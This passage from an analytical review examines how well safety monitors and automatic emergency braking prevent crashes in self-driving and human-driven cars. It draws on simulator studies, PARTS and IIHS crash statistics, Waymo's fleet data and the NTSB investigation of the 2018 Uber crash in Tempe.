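On the long routes, TCP had the fewest collisions of the three drivers without the monitor and the most with it. The monitor cut TCP's collision rate by 35%, compared with 79% for UniAD and 84% for VAD. This resembles the reversal between C2 and C5, but it is weak evidence for the same effect. The three drivers are unrelated, not successive versions of one driver, and they completed less than 10% of each long route on average, so the rates are based on few kilometres of driving. On the short routes, TCP did best both with and without the monitor.

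*AutoAgent0* (2026) reports tests of a safety monitor with three driving systems on Fail2Drive, a set of CARLA routes with unusual situations such as animals crossing the road. Adding the monitor raised the share of routes completed successfully from 32% to 69% for UniAD, from 63% to 83% for SparseDriveV2 and from 85% to 90% for BridgeDrive. Failures fell by just over half for the first two systems and by about a third for BridgeDrive.

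Falling coverage could explain why the monitor helped a good driver less. Another possible explanation is that the monitor and BridgeDrive shared a flaw, since the monitor took its main object detector from BridgeDrive. When BridgeDrive was also driving, both could miss the same object, a common-cause failure to which the other two drivers were less exposed. In any case, there was no reversal, since the vehicle with the best driver was still the best vehicle.

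### Fewer collisions, more stops

A monitor can prevent collisions by keeping the car from moving. *AutoAgent0* adds the parts of its monitor to SparseDriveV2 one at a time, which separates the monitor's effect on collisions from its effect on finishing the route.

| Version | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| With rule-based checks of each plan | 0.095 | 60.0% |
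| With additional object detection as well | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| With a language model that plans a way out as well | 0.145 | 83.4% |

The rule-based checks alone removed almost four fifths of the collisions, but slightly fewer routes succeeded. If the monitor rejects every plan and has no alternative, the car brakes, and it fails the route if it is still waiting behind an obstacle when time runs out. Better object detection reduced collisions and increased route success, because the monitor missed fewer road users and rejected fewer safe plans. In the last version, a language model that can interpret images chooses a manoeuvre such as reversing or passing on the left, and the rules check it before the car carries it out. More routes succeeded, but collisions nearly tripled compared with the version that only braked. Which version is best depends on how much weight is given to avoiding collisions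 compared with avoiding stranded cars.

The same researchers tried six other monitoring methods on this driver, and all six lowered its success rate. A monitor based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) reduced it from 63.8% to 55.6%. This result is weak evidence about RSS itself, because the test set-up could overrule the monitor. The set-up scored both the braking plan and the driver's own plan, then carried out the one with the higher score. In one run with animals crossing, RSS required braking, but the driver's plan scored higher and the car hit them. The Simplex designs with a safety proof do not allow the RSS condition to be overruled.

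Timing matters as much as the rule. On average, Wang and colleagues found that their monitor took over before 94% of violations, a category that includes running a stop sign as well as colliding. But only 64% of its takeovers came within three seconds of a violation, so more than a third were unnecessary by their definition. They then varied how many warnings the monitor needed before taking over from UniAD:

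- After a single warning, it caught every violation, but only 30% of its takeovers were necessary, and the car succeeded on 30% of the routes.
- After four warnings in five checks, it still caught every violation, 67% of its takeovers were necessary, and the car succeeded on 60% of the routes.
- After eight warnings in ten checks, it caught only half of the violations, and the car succeeded on 20% of the routes.

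This comparison used only ten routes, so one route changes the success rate by ten percentage points. The pattern is still plausible, since a monitor that reacts too quickly interrupts safe driving and one that reacts too slowly intervenes too late.

Counting collisions alone would miss these drawbacks. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) compares monitor designs on collisions, whether the car reaches its destination and how long it takes. A monitor may also make the ride less comfortable for passengers. In a second, photorealistic simulator, the monitor in *AutoAgent0* raised SparseDriveV2's success rate from 48.8% to 63.6% but lowered its comfort score from 93.4 to 76.0.

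### Monitors trained on crashes

The highest coverage figures come from monitors tested on the kinds of crash they were designed to catch. In *D2MON*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues built an add-on monitor for Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. The monitor is a neural network trained on crashes to recognize what traffic looks like just before one.

The researchers collected crashes by running a program that repeatedly changed how nearby simulated vehicles moved, to find movements that would make Apollo hit one of them from behind. Ten hours of searching produced nine crashes, which the researchers sorted into two groups. They then varied the other vehicles' speeds by up to 10% to produce about 500 crashes in each group. The finished monitor uses the last 1.25 seconds of traffic to predict, four times a second, whether the next two seconds will be dangerous, and it applies full braking if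 it predicts danger.

Apollo caused a crash in 62.2% of 500 trials without the monitor and in 0.6% of 500 trials with it, or three crashes. The paper reports both 303 and 313 crashes without the monitor, while 62.2% would be 311, but the difference is too small to matter.

The researchers produced the 500 trials by varying crashes from the same two groups that they had used for training, and the map was a simple two-lane road. The result shows that the monitor recognises slight variations of the crashes it was trained on. The trials did not measure its coverage of pedestrians, junctions or any other kind of hazard.

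False interventions may be a serious problem too. In a separate test of its predictions, the monitor wrongly predicted danger in 1.2% of cases for one group of crashes and 1.7% for the other. At four predictions a second, the same rates on the road would mean braking hard for no reason about three or four times a minute. Ordinary traffic might trigger fewer false alarms, because a quarter of the test trials were deliberate near misses. But the crash trials don't show whether it would, because they were all variations on known crashes, with no ordinary driving. They also counted only crashes in which Apollo hit the vehicle ahead, so they would have missed any in which Apollo braked suddenly and was hit from behind.

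A monitor that learns from one driving program's crashes depends even more closely on that program than a lidar braking system does. If Baidu changes its software, the old crashes may disappear and new ones may look different. *EvoEye* (2026) proposes keeping such a monitor up to date by using the current version to guide the choice of new scenarios, so that limited simulation time goes towards its remaining weaknesses. Ordinary retraining collects more simulated trips without regard to what the monitor can already do.

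The monitor can also influence how the driver learns. *ShieldNN* (2020) describes a filter that replaces unsafe control commands with safe ones, whichever driver produced them. In CARLA, it reduced collisions with obstacles by 99.4% to 100%. Drivers trained without the filter earned 28% less reward than those trained with it over the same number of attempts. The filter makes training more efficient, but Terrosi and colleagues left open whether a driver trained with its monitor's help would reduce the monitor's coverage even further. Such a driver might learn to avoid only the hazards that the monitor can handle.

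### Two driving systems that check each other

Another way to find hazards is to run two driving systems side by side and look for disagreement. Selva Kumar (2024) did this in six towns in the CARLA simulator for *Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology with the chipmaker NXP. A module compares the two systems' estimates of the car's position, the objects they detect and the paths they plan. It flags hazardous situations so that engineers can study them and update the software, but it doesn't brake the car.

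| Hazard | Present | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle follows too closely | 73 | 69 | 4 | 6 |
| The two systems disagree about the car's position | 21 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| The car follows another vehicle too closely | 25 | 18 | 7 | 10 |
| All | 119 | 104 | 15 | 16 |

The module did worst on following too closely, the hazard that the car itself creates. Ten of its 28 alarms for this hazard were false, often because it misjudged other vehicles' movements at turns or traffic lights. A false alarm from a module that only records data wastes an engineer's time, but one that triggered the brakes could cause a crash.

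The count of 119 hazards is also incomplete. Selva Kumar identified them by watching a combined picture of what the two systems had detected, so an object that both systems missed would not appear. In one town, both missed a bicycle. The module's 87% success rate therefore applies only to hazards that at least one system detected.

The module also uses a weakness in one of the systems, which can't detect vehicles behind the car. The other system can, so their object counts differ when a vehicle approaches from behind, which helps the module recognise that someone is following. If an update gave both systems a rear view, the car would have better information for driving, but the module would lose this clue. Selva Kumar tuned the thresholds by hand for these two systems on the same test set-up and notes that other systems may need different ones.

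### Trials with real vehicles

A group at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany has tested its monitor, the Connected Dependability Cage, on real vehicles. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a version for parcel delivery. The monitor calculates a zone around the vehicle from its braking distance. The zone grows with speed and bends in the direction of steering. If the lidar detects an obstacle inside the zone, the vehicle makes an emergency stop. A second check stops the vehicle if the camera image is too blurred, for example because leaves cover the lens. After a stop, a human operator, who can work remotely, must decide when the vehicle may continue.

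The researchers first tested a model car on an indoor track, then PLUTO, a full-size electric vehicle, on a test track in Braunschweig. They drove PLUTO towards a stationary obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h and adjusted the monitor until the vehicle met their target of stopping at least one metre short throughout that range. The trials don't show how the monitor would perform at other speeds or with moving obstacles.

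False interventions became a problem when testing moved outdoors. The data from PLUTO's eight lidars contained more noise, including "ghost points" where there was no object. The researchers had to add filters before the vehicle could drive several laps without stopping unnecessarily. Even then, the software didn't always distinguish the road surface from real obstacles.

In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) tested two newer monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. One of them, the function monitor, compares the outputs of a camera-based neural network and a lidar-based one. The researchers stuck a poster of a car on a box and placed the box in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified it as a truck, while the lidar network recognised no vehicle. When the box entered the safety zone, the function monitor detected the disagreement and triggered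 an emergency stop.

Stopping was the right response because there was a box in the way. But the monitor reacted to the disagreement between the two networks, not to the box. If both networks had missed the box, they would have agreed and the monitor would not have acted. With only two networks, the monitor also can't determine which one is wrong. The full design uses a majority vote among several networks.

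The anomaly monitor looks for scenes unlike those in the training data. In its test, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The camera network had learned to recognise pedestrians, but not in this position. The monitor flagged the scene, stopped the car and recorded the data, which the researchers used to retrain the network. In the second run, the network recognised the person as a pedestrian, so the monitor raised no alarm and didn't stop the car.

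Aslam and colleagues regard this as a success because the system learned from an unfamiliar scene. The result also shows that retraining can move responsibility from the monitor to the main driving system. Before retraining, the monitor stopped the car. Afterwards, safety depended on whether the main system would plan a safe path around or in front of the pedestrian it had recognised, which the test did not examine. The second attempt also repeated the scene used for retraining, so it doesn't show whether the network would recognise a different person lying in a different place.

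The Clausthal trials show that the monitors can run on a real vehicle and respond to staged hazards. They provide no coverage figure or rate of false interventions. In the 2026 trials, the researchers tested each monitor separately and did not test the switch to the fallback perception software, which the design relies on when the neural networks are unreliable.

### What a simulator can isolate

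A simulation contains the true position of every object, so researchers can give the monitor this information and see which collisions remain. In the short-route tests by Wang and colleagues, the monitor cut the collision rate by an average of 51% with its own camera-based perception and by 57% with perfect information. Most of the remaining collisions therefore had other causes, such as wrong predictions or a late takeover. In *AutoAgent0*, perfect information raised the success rate from 83.4% to 90.3%, and the researchers concluded that perception was the main remaining limit. That conclusion holds for finishing routes, but about three quarters of the collisions remained even with perfect information. Researchers can't make this comparison on a real road, because no vehicle has perfect information.

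Researchers can also isolate a single fault, as in the Perception Simplex tests. Exact replay isolates a single intervention, which let Terrosi and colleagues link each prevented crash to one that would otherwise have happened. In these replays, the traffic before the intervention can't respond to the monitor. When the monitor can act throughout a trip, as in the later CARLA experiments, the results include any collisions it causes. But their number depends on how the simulated drivers behind the car react to sudden braking, and real drivers may react later or not at all.

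Computing time is easy to overlook in a simulation that runs slower than real time, because the software gets extra time to compute unless the researchers deliberately add the delay. The language model in *AutoAgent0* typically takes about 4.7 seconds to answer one request for a recovery manoeuvre, during which a real car at 50 km/h would travel about 65 metres. In a test with a different language model, simulating one second of driving with the monitor took about 17 seconds of real time.

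The most serious limitation is the mix of hazards, because the drivers in these experiments got into hazardous situations very often. Without its monitor, UniAD had more than ten collisions per kilometre. A driver fit for public roads probably already avoids most of the hazards behind those collisions, so coverage measured with UniAD is weak evidence about coverage of the hazards that remain. Simulating a mature driver until it had crashed often enough to measure coverage could take millions of miles. Starting each run from a hazardous situation would take less simulation, but as with any standard set of hazards, the mix may not match the hazards the driver itself would get into.

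## Crash statistics from vehicles on public roads

Crash records from public roads reflect the real mix of hazards, which a simulator can only imitate. But to measure what a safety monitor contributes, researchers need to compare vehicles that have one with similar vehicles that don't. Researchers can make this comparison for automatic emergency braking in human-driven cars, because carmakers sold millions of cars with the system and millions without it. For driverless cars, they have only the crash rates of whole fleets.

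### Emergency braking behind human drivers

The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers and the US government share data. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combines police crash reports from 16 states with equipment records for 98 million cars and light trucks from nine carmakers, covering model years 2015 to 2023. It estimates that emergency braking cut crashes into the vehicle ahead by 49%.

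Police reports don't show how far each car drives, so PARTS used the number of times another vehicle ran into the back of the car as a substitute for mileage. This assumes that such crashes become more common the more a car drives, but don't depend on the car's own emergency braking. PARTS (2025), the partnership's earlier study of the same vehicles, gives the counts.

| Cars | Hit the vehicle ahead | Another vehicle hit them from behind | Ratio |
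|---|---|---|---|
| With emergency braking | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.316 |
| Without it | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.756 |

Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 0.42, a reduction of 58%. The published reduction is smaller because PARTS adjusted for the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit, the model year and other differences. Cars with emergency braking tend to be newer, and newer cars crash less for other reasons too.

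That adjustment is getting harder to make because so few recent cars lack the system. For model years 2020 onwards, PARTS used only equipped cars and assumed that the earlier trend among unequipped cars would have continued. The estimated effect is largest for the newest cars (51.6% for model years 2021 to 2023, compared with 45.5% for 2015 to 2017), and the estimate for those cars also depends most on this assumption.

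A more awkward flaw in the substitute for mileage is that it can make a harm look like a benefit. If needless braking led other drivers to hit these cars from behind more often, the method would count the extra crashes as extra driving. Suppose emergency braking halved the crashes into vehicles ahead but raised the crashes from behind by 10%. The estimated reduction would be 1 − 0.5/1.1, or 55%, instead of 50%. Some evidence suggests that this isn't happening on a large scale. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, cites a PARTS analysis based on actual mileage, in which cars with emergency braking were hit from behind slightly less often, if anything. If so, the 49% is a little too low.

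The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, also found that emergency braking cut the number of times pickup trucks hit vehicles ahead, per registered truck, by 43%, according to F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say*. A study by General Motors and the University of Michigan, based on more than 700,000 crashes involving the company's 2020 to 2024 models, found a 57% reduction in injury crashes, according to CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026).

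The benefit is smaller in the worst crashes. PARTS found 55% fewer crashes with at least a moderate injury, but 42% fewer with a serious or fatal injury. It suggests that very high speeds and impaired drivers may be part of the reason. Emergency braking was also less effective in the dark, in bad weather and on curves. The earlier study found it less effective when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, a bus or a large truck. All these figures are for cars built with the system, including any whose drivers had switched it off.

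In the crash-rate equation, 49% is roughly the coverage for one type of crash. It reflects warnings as well as automatic braking, because every car with emergency braking in the PARTS data also warned its driver. *Do Automated Vehicle Crash Avoidance Technologies Keep Us Safe?* (2019), a research summary from the Washington Traffic Safety Commission (WTSC), cites insurance data in which warnings alone cut front-to-rear crashes by 27%, and warnings and automatic braking together cut them by 50%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from drivers braking in response to the warning.

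The same summary describes a study by Cicchino and Luby of the crashes that cars with emergency braking still have. Of these crashes, 25.3% involved something unusual, such as a turning vehicle or an icy road, compared with 15.9% of crashes by cars without the system. If emergency braking halves rear-end crashes overall, it prevents about 56% of ordinary ones and only about 20% of unusual ones. This calculation is rough because it combines two data sets, but it gives a real-world example of the split between easy and hard hazards. A later study, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, also found that cars with emergency braking make up a larger share of rear-end crashes on curves and slippery roads.

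### Pedestrians and darkness

The evidence on pedestrians is less consistent. According to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), cars whose emergency braking detects pedestrians had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than other cars, and 30% fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries. At night on roads without streetlights, they did no better than other cars. PARTS found a reduction in pedestrian crashes of only 8.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6% to 13.2%, and detected no difference in the reduction between light and dark conditions.

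Differences in study design may explain some of the gap. Jessica Cicchino's paper on the IIHS study, *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, compares cars of the same models with and without the system, which was an optional extra. The cars are alike, but buyers who pay extra for a safety feature may also be more careful drivers. PARTS covered many more models and included crashes involving cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, whom some systems may detect less well.

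The IIHS result on darkness deserves more weight than the PARTS result. PARTS had only about 4,200 relevant crashes of equipped cars and used a deliberately conservative test for differences between conditions, so it could easily have missed a difference. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* notes that most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night, which makes performance in darkness especially important.

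The motoring organisation AAA found that cars avoided the pedestrian in 60% of its night-time tests in 2025, up from none in 2019, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. High-visibility clothing helped some cars detect a pedestrian but stopped others from detecting one at all. The PARTS data stop at 2023 models, so they can't confirm that newer systems also perform better at night on public roads.

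The US standard for emergency braking, FMVSS 127, requires more than today's systems reliably do. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year. Most carmakers still have until September 2029 to comply, though NHTSA has proposed extending the deadline to 2031. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA asks the public for data on false-positive braking and its risks, which the crash studies measure poorly. A carmakers' association is challenging the standard in court, but the case has been on hold since February 2025. Safety campaigners quoted by Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in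 New Cars*, call the delay unnecessary.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

In July 2026, IIHS published *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent comparison of Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers. It found that the taxis had 68% fewer crashes per mile and 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. The human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same places and years. The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo had 4% more crashes than human drivers, but the sample was small.

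Deciding which crashes to count was difficult. Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Until a 2025 amendment, this included trivial events such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. But human drivers leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported. The IIHS researchers removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes in which the automation was off. They then judged which of the remaining 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. An airbag deployment made a crash reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not.

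Only 22% of the crashes qualified. Of these, 89 were Waymo's, including 64 in driverless operation. With so few crashes, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere between about 59% and 75%. The judgement about reporting could affect the estimate more than chance does. If twice as many of Waymo's crashes had qualified, the reduction would have been 36%. That is an extreme assumption, and the reduction in injury crashes was larger, so it is hard to attribute the whole result to classifying crashes in Waymo's favor.

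IIHS criticizes the federal data because the order doesn't require companies to report their mileage or to say how much of it involved a human driver. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, but the other companies don't, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates. IIHS concludes that the current system can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, also want companies to release their mileage, with enough detail about where the cars drive to allow a fair comparison.

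Waymo publishes and updates its own crash analysis. Through December 2025, its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver and had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.90. Crashes with a serious or fatal injury were 92% less frequent, as were injury crashes involving pedestrians.

The benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, on the same types of road, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts it in two ways.

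The first correction is for under-reporting. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police, so it divides the reported rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the human benchmark would be about 2.65 crashes per million miles and the reduction about 73%. The 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city. However, Waymo applies no such correction to crashes in which an airbag deployed, and its rate of those crashes was 83% lower than the human benchmark.

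The second adjustment is for where the cars drive. Crowded districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, and taxis go where their customers are. Scanlon and colleagues report that Waymo's early tests in San Francisco took place in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch, the expected human crash rate for the streets its cars used was more than 30% above that average. If a fleet has half the county's average crash rate but drives where humans crash 30% more often than average, its crash rate is 62% below the human rate for those streets, rather than 50%. Waymo therefore weights its benchmark by the miles it drives in each area. This may explain some of the difference in San Francisco between Waymo's figure of 90% fewer injury crashes and the 35% reduction from IIHS, though IIHS also counted crashes without injuries.

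After both adjustments, the human benchmark still includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars without emergency braking. A sober driver in a new car with emergency braking would be a stricter benchmark and a closer comparison for a driving system with a monitor.

Waymo's breakdown of injury crashes by type shows a weaker result for front-to-rear crashes. Its cars had 57 of these, 44% fewer than the 102 expected from the benchmark. At junctions, they had 10 crashes with other vehicles, compared with 262 expected. Crashes caused by needless braking would appear in the front-to-rear group, but so would those in which someone ran into a Waymo car waiting at a red light. To match police records, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. For example, if one of its cars braked for a plastic bag and the two cars behind it collided with each other, the crash would not count.

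### Why fleet data don't isolate the monitor

A company that relies on a safety monitor installs it in every car, so its fleet has no cars without one to compare with. The companies also don't publish how often their monitors intervene. The invented cases below all produce Waymo's published rate of 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, so they can't be told apart by that rate alone.

| Case | Hazardous situations per million miles | Coverage | Crashes the monitor causes | All crashes | Crashes without the monitor |
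|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong monitor | 7.0 | 90% | 0.01 | 0.71 | 7.0 |
| Weak monitor | 0.8 | 15% | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.8 |
| Harmful monitor | 0.6 | 10% | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.6 |

With the strong monitor, the main driving system would crash more often than the human benchmark if it drove alone. With the harmful monitor, the company could improve safety by switching the monitor off. The crash rate is the same in both cases, but a developer about to replace the main driving system needs to know which one is true, and so does a regulator deciding whether to require monitors.

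Comparing companies' crash rates is not much help in judging how well their safety monitors work. Even if every company published its mileage, the fleets would still differ in sensors, maps, cities, speeds and the quality of the main driving system. A fleet with a better monitor might have fewer crashes because the same company also wrote better driving software.

The PARTS method can't fill the gap either. In place of mileage, it needs a count of some type of crash that the technology doesn't affect. Scanlon and colleagues doubt that such a type exists for an ADS, which controls everything the car does. Even how often other drivers hit the car from behind depends on how the ADS brakes.

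### From human drivers to an ADS

The 49% comes from human drivers and doesn't show that a monitor would also halve the rear-end crashes of an ADS. The main difficulty is that the two kinds of driver crash for different reasons. A typical rear-end crash happens when someone is looking at a phone while the car ahead stops on a straight, dry road. Emergency braking is good at preventing this, and the driver's distraction doesn't affect it. An ADS isn't distracted by phones, and if its remaining hazards are mostly unusual ones, the monitor will face the cases in which emergency braking works least well.

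Rough figures from Cicchino and Luby's study put emergency braking's coverage at 56% for ordinary hazards and 20% for unusual ones. At those rates, coverage would be about 27% for a vehicle whose hazards were 80% unusual. Coverage for an ADS could be even lower, because a monitor may share more causes of failure with the main driving system than emergency braking shares with a distracted driver.

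The warning is also useless when no one is in the driver's seat. With a human driver, the system can warn early and leave the decision to someone who may have noticed something the system didn't detect. When an ADS is driving, the monitor has to either brake or do nothing, unless the designers have given the ADS a way to respond to a warning.

An ADS's safety monitor has some advantages over emergency braking in a human-driven car. It can use lidar, which ordinary cars lack, and it may also be able to steer. It can check a plan before the car follows it, which is impossible with a human driver's intentions. The monitor's effect could therefore be larger than that of emergency braking, but statistics from human drivers can't show whether it is.

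### Data that could isolate the effect

Companies could measure the monitor's contribution with data they probably already have. Scanlon and colleagues note that an ADS's sensors record the exact movements of the car and the road users around it. For each real intervention, engineers can use these logs to simulate what the main driving system would have done without it. This reverses the experiment by Terrosi and colleagues, who replayed simulated crashes with the monitor switched on.

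Suppose a fleet logs 1,000 interventions, and 30 of them end in a crash when engineers replay them without the monitor. The other 970 interventions were false. If the fleet also had 10 crashes that the monitor failed to prevent, the monitor's coverage is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Engineers would also replay real crashes that followed an intervention, to find any that the monitor caused.

The replay's weak point is how it handles other road users. Once the simulated car takes a different course from the real one, the log no longer shows what a pedestrian would have done, so a model has to predict it. Small errors matter because most interventions are false. If the simulation wrongly turned 2% of the 970 false interventions into crashes, the apparent coverage would rise to 83%. An outside reviewer would need the rules for the replay as well as the results, and ideally the company would set those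 rules before looking at the logs.

A company can also run a monitor silently, so that it records when it would have braked but doesn't brake. This measures false interventions without simulation, because if the monitor would have braked and nothing happened, braking would have been unnecessary. The recordings can't show how drivers behind would have reacted to the braking. Measuring coverage this way in a driverless car would mean allowing crashes that the company could have prevented, which is hard to justify. Running a new monitor silently while the old one stays active is safer. But the old monitor will then step in during some of the hazards that the new one should be judged on, so engineers have to simulate those cases.

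Staged software releases come closest to the comparisons available for human drivers. A company would install a new monitor in a random half of its cars and leave everything else unchanged, including the main driving system. Both halves would drive in the same cities in the same weeks, so weather, traffic and road mix would be about equal. Scanlon and colleagues mention earlier versions of an ADS as a possible benchmark, but an ordinary before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of a new monitor from that of other changes in the same update. Random assignment would isolate the monitor's effect, provided any other updates went to both groups. The comparison would also include crashes that the monitor causes, at least if the company counted those in which nothing touched its own car.

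The trial would probably compare two monitors, or two settings of the same monitor, since few companies would send out driverless cars without one. It would also be slow, because at a rate of 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, detecting a 20% difference would typically take about 500 million miles of driving in each group.

Counting more frequent events would give an answer sooner, but hard braking is a poor choice because a monitor that brakes more often raises the count whether or not it prevents any crashes. Minor collisions are a better choice, and they are common. In 43% of the collisions Waymo reported, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. But a monitor that prevents scrapes in car parks may not protect a cyclist at a junction, so the company would still have to show that monitors that reduce minor collisions also tend to reduce serious ones.

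## Investigations of crashes and recalls

A crash investigation can establish which part of a car acted, when it acted and what it had detected, none of which appears in a fleet's crash rate. One well-documented crash can prove that a kind of failure is possible, but not how often it happens, because investigators start from trips that went wrong and don't count trips where the same weakness did no harm. In the best-documented case, the car came with a safety monitor, but the monitor was off.

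### A test car without its emergency braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own ADS to the car, a Volvo XC90. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to be ready to take over. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

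| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the software treats as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, then predicts that it will travel along the next lane |
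| 1.5 | 43.8 | She is an unknown object again, partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | She is a bicycle in the car's path, and it is too late to steer around her |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The software sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The employee takes the steering wheel |

The sensors worked, but the software failed because it discarded an object's earlier positions each time it changed the classification, so it never detected that the pedestrian was walking across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its test drivers told investigators that they often encountered people crossing this way.

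The ADS did nothing for a second after it recognised the emergency, as Uber had designed it to. It could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared and increase its braking by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a crash required exceeding either limit, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the employee could take over. If the crash was still unavoidable within those limits, the car slowed gently instead of braking as hard as they allowed. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the pause because it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

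The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the pause began. The table gives a rough calculation of what braking from that moment could have achieved, ignoring her movement.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What the car did | 39 mph (63 km/h) |
| Braking within Uber's limits, with no pause | About 35 mph (56 km/h) |
| 7 m/s² immediately | About 17 mph (28 km/h) |
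| The most the tyres and road allowed (0.92 g) immediately | Stops just short of her |

Removing the pause alone would have made little difference, because under Uber's limits braking would still have been increasing when the car reached her. The limit on how quickly braking could increase mattered more. The figures in the last two rows are optimistic because real brakes need time to take effect.

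### What Volvo's system might have done

Volvo had equipped the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, gives two reasons. Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for which system's command took priority if both sent a command to brake.

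These were real engineering problems. Two radars that interfere with each other can both fail from the same cause, and a monitor is of little use if the unit that receives its commands can't rank them against the other system's. But both problems had solutions, and after the crash Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority.

Volvo simulated what its system would have done in Tempe, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and crossing angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. With no response from the driver, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

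In the 17 successful runs, slowing down gave the pedestrian time to walk clear. This could plausibly have happened in the real crash too, because the damage was slightly towards the passenger side, the direction she was walking. A monitor that brakes too late to stop can therefore still prevent a crash with a pedestrian who keeps walking, but not with one who freezes in the lane.

The simulation may have overstated what Volvo's system could do. It assumed the sensors worked perfectly and the pedestrian walked in a straight line at constant speed. According to the NTSB, the system could avoid or soften pedestrian collisions at car speeds of up to 43 mph, but the car was travelling at almost 45 mph a few seconds before impact. The system could also cut the speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian, or 30 mph for a cyclist. Slowing from about 43 mph to below 10 mph requires a larger cut than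 either of those limits.

Physical tests give some independent support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety centre, drove the same model at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it. In European safety tests, another Volvo with the same generation of technology avoided an adult crossing its path at up to 60 km/h (37 mph), slightly below the speed of the car in Tempe.

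All 20 runs were variations on one hazard, which investigators studied because someone had died, so the 17 successes do not show that coverage was 85%. Measuring coverage would require a sample drawn from all the hazardous situations that Uber's ADS got into.

Judging from the two designs, Volvo's system was well placed to catch this error, because the mistake lay in how Uber's software handled its tracking history and the two systems came from different companies. The NTSB concluded only that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. It found that by switching the system off without replacing its "full capabilities", Uber had removed a layer of redundancy and increased the risk of testing on public roads.

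### The employee as safety monitor

The NTSB named the probable cause as the employee's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, rather than the missing emergency braking. The phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards it, including one 26.5-second glance on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

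With Volvo's automatic braking off and Uber's own emergency braking restricted, the operator was the main remaining safety monitor. Uber had weakened this monitoring too, by cutting the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash and rarely reviewing the videos that would have shown phone use. The NTSB listed poor oversight of operators and inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

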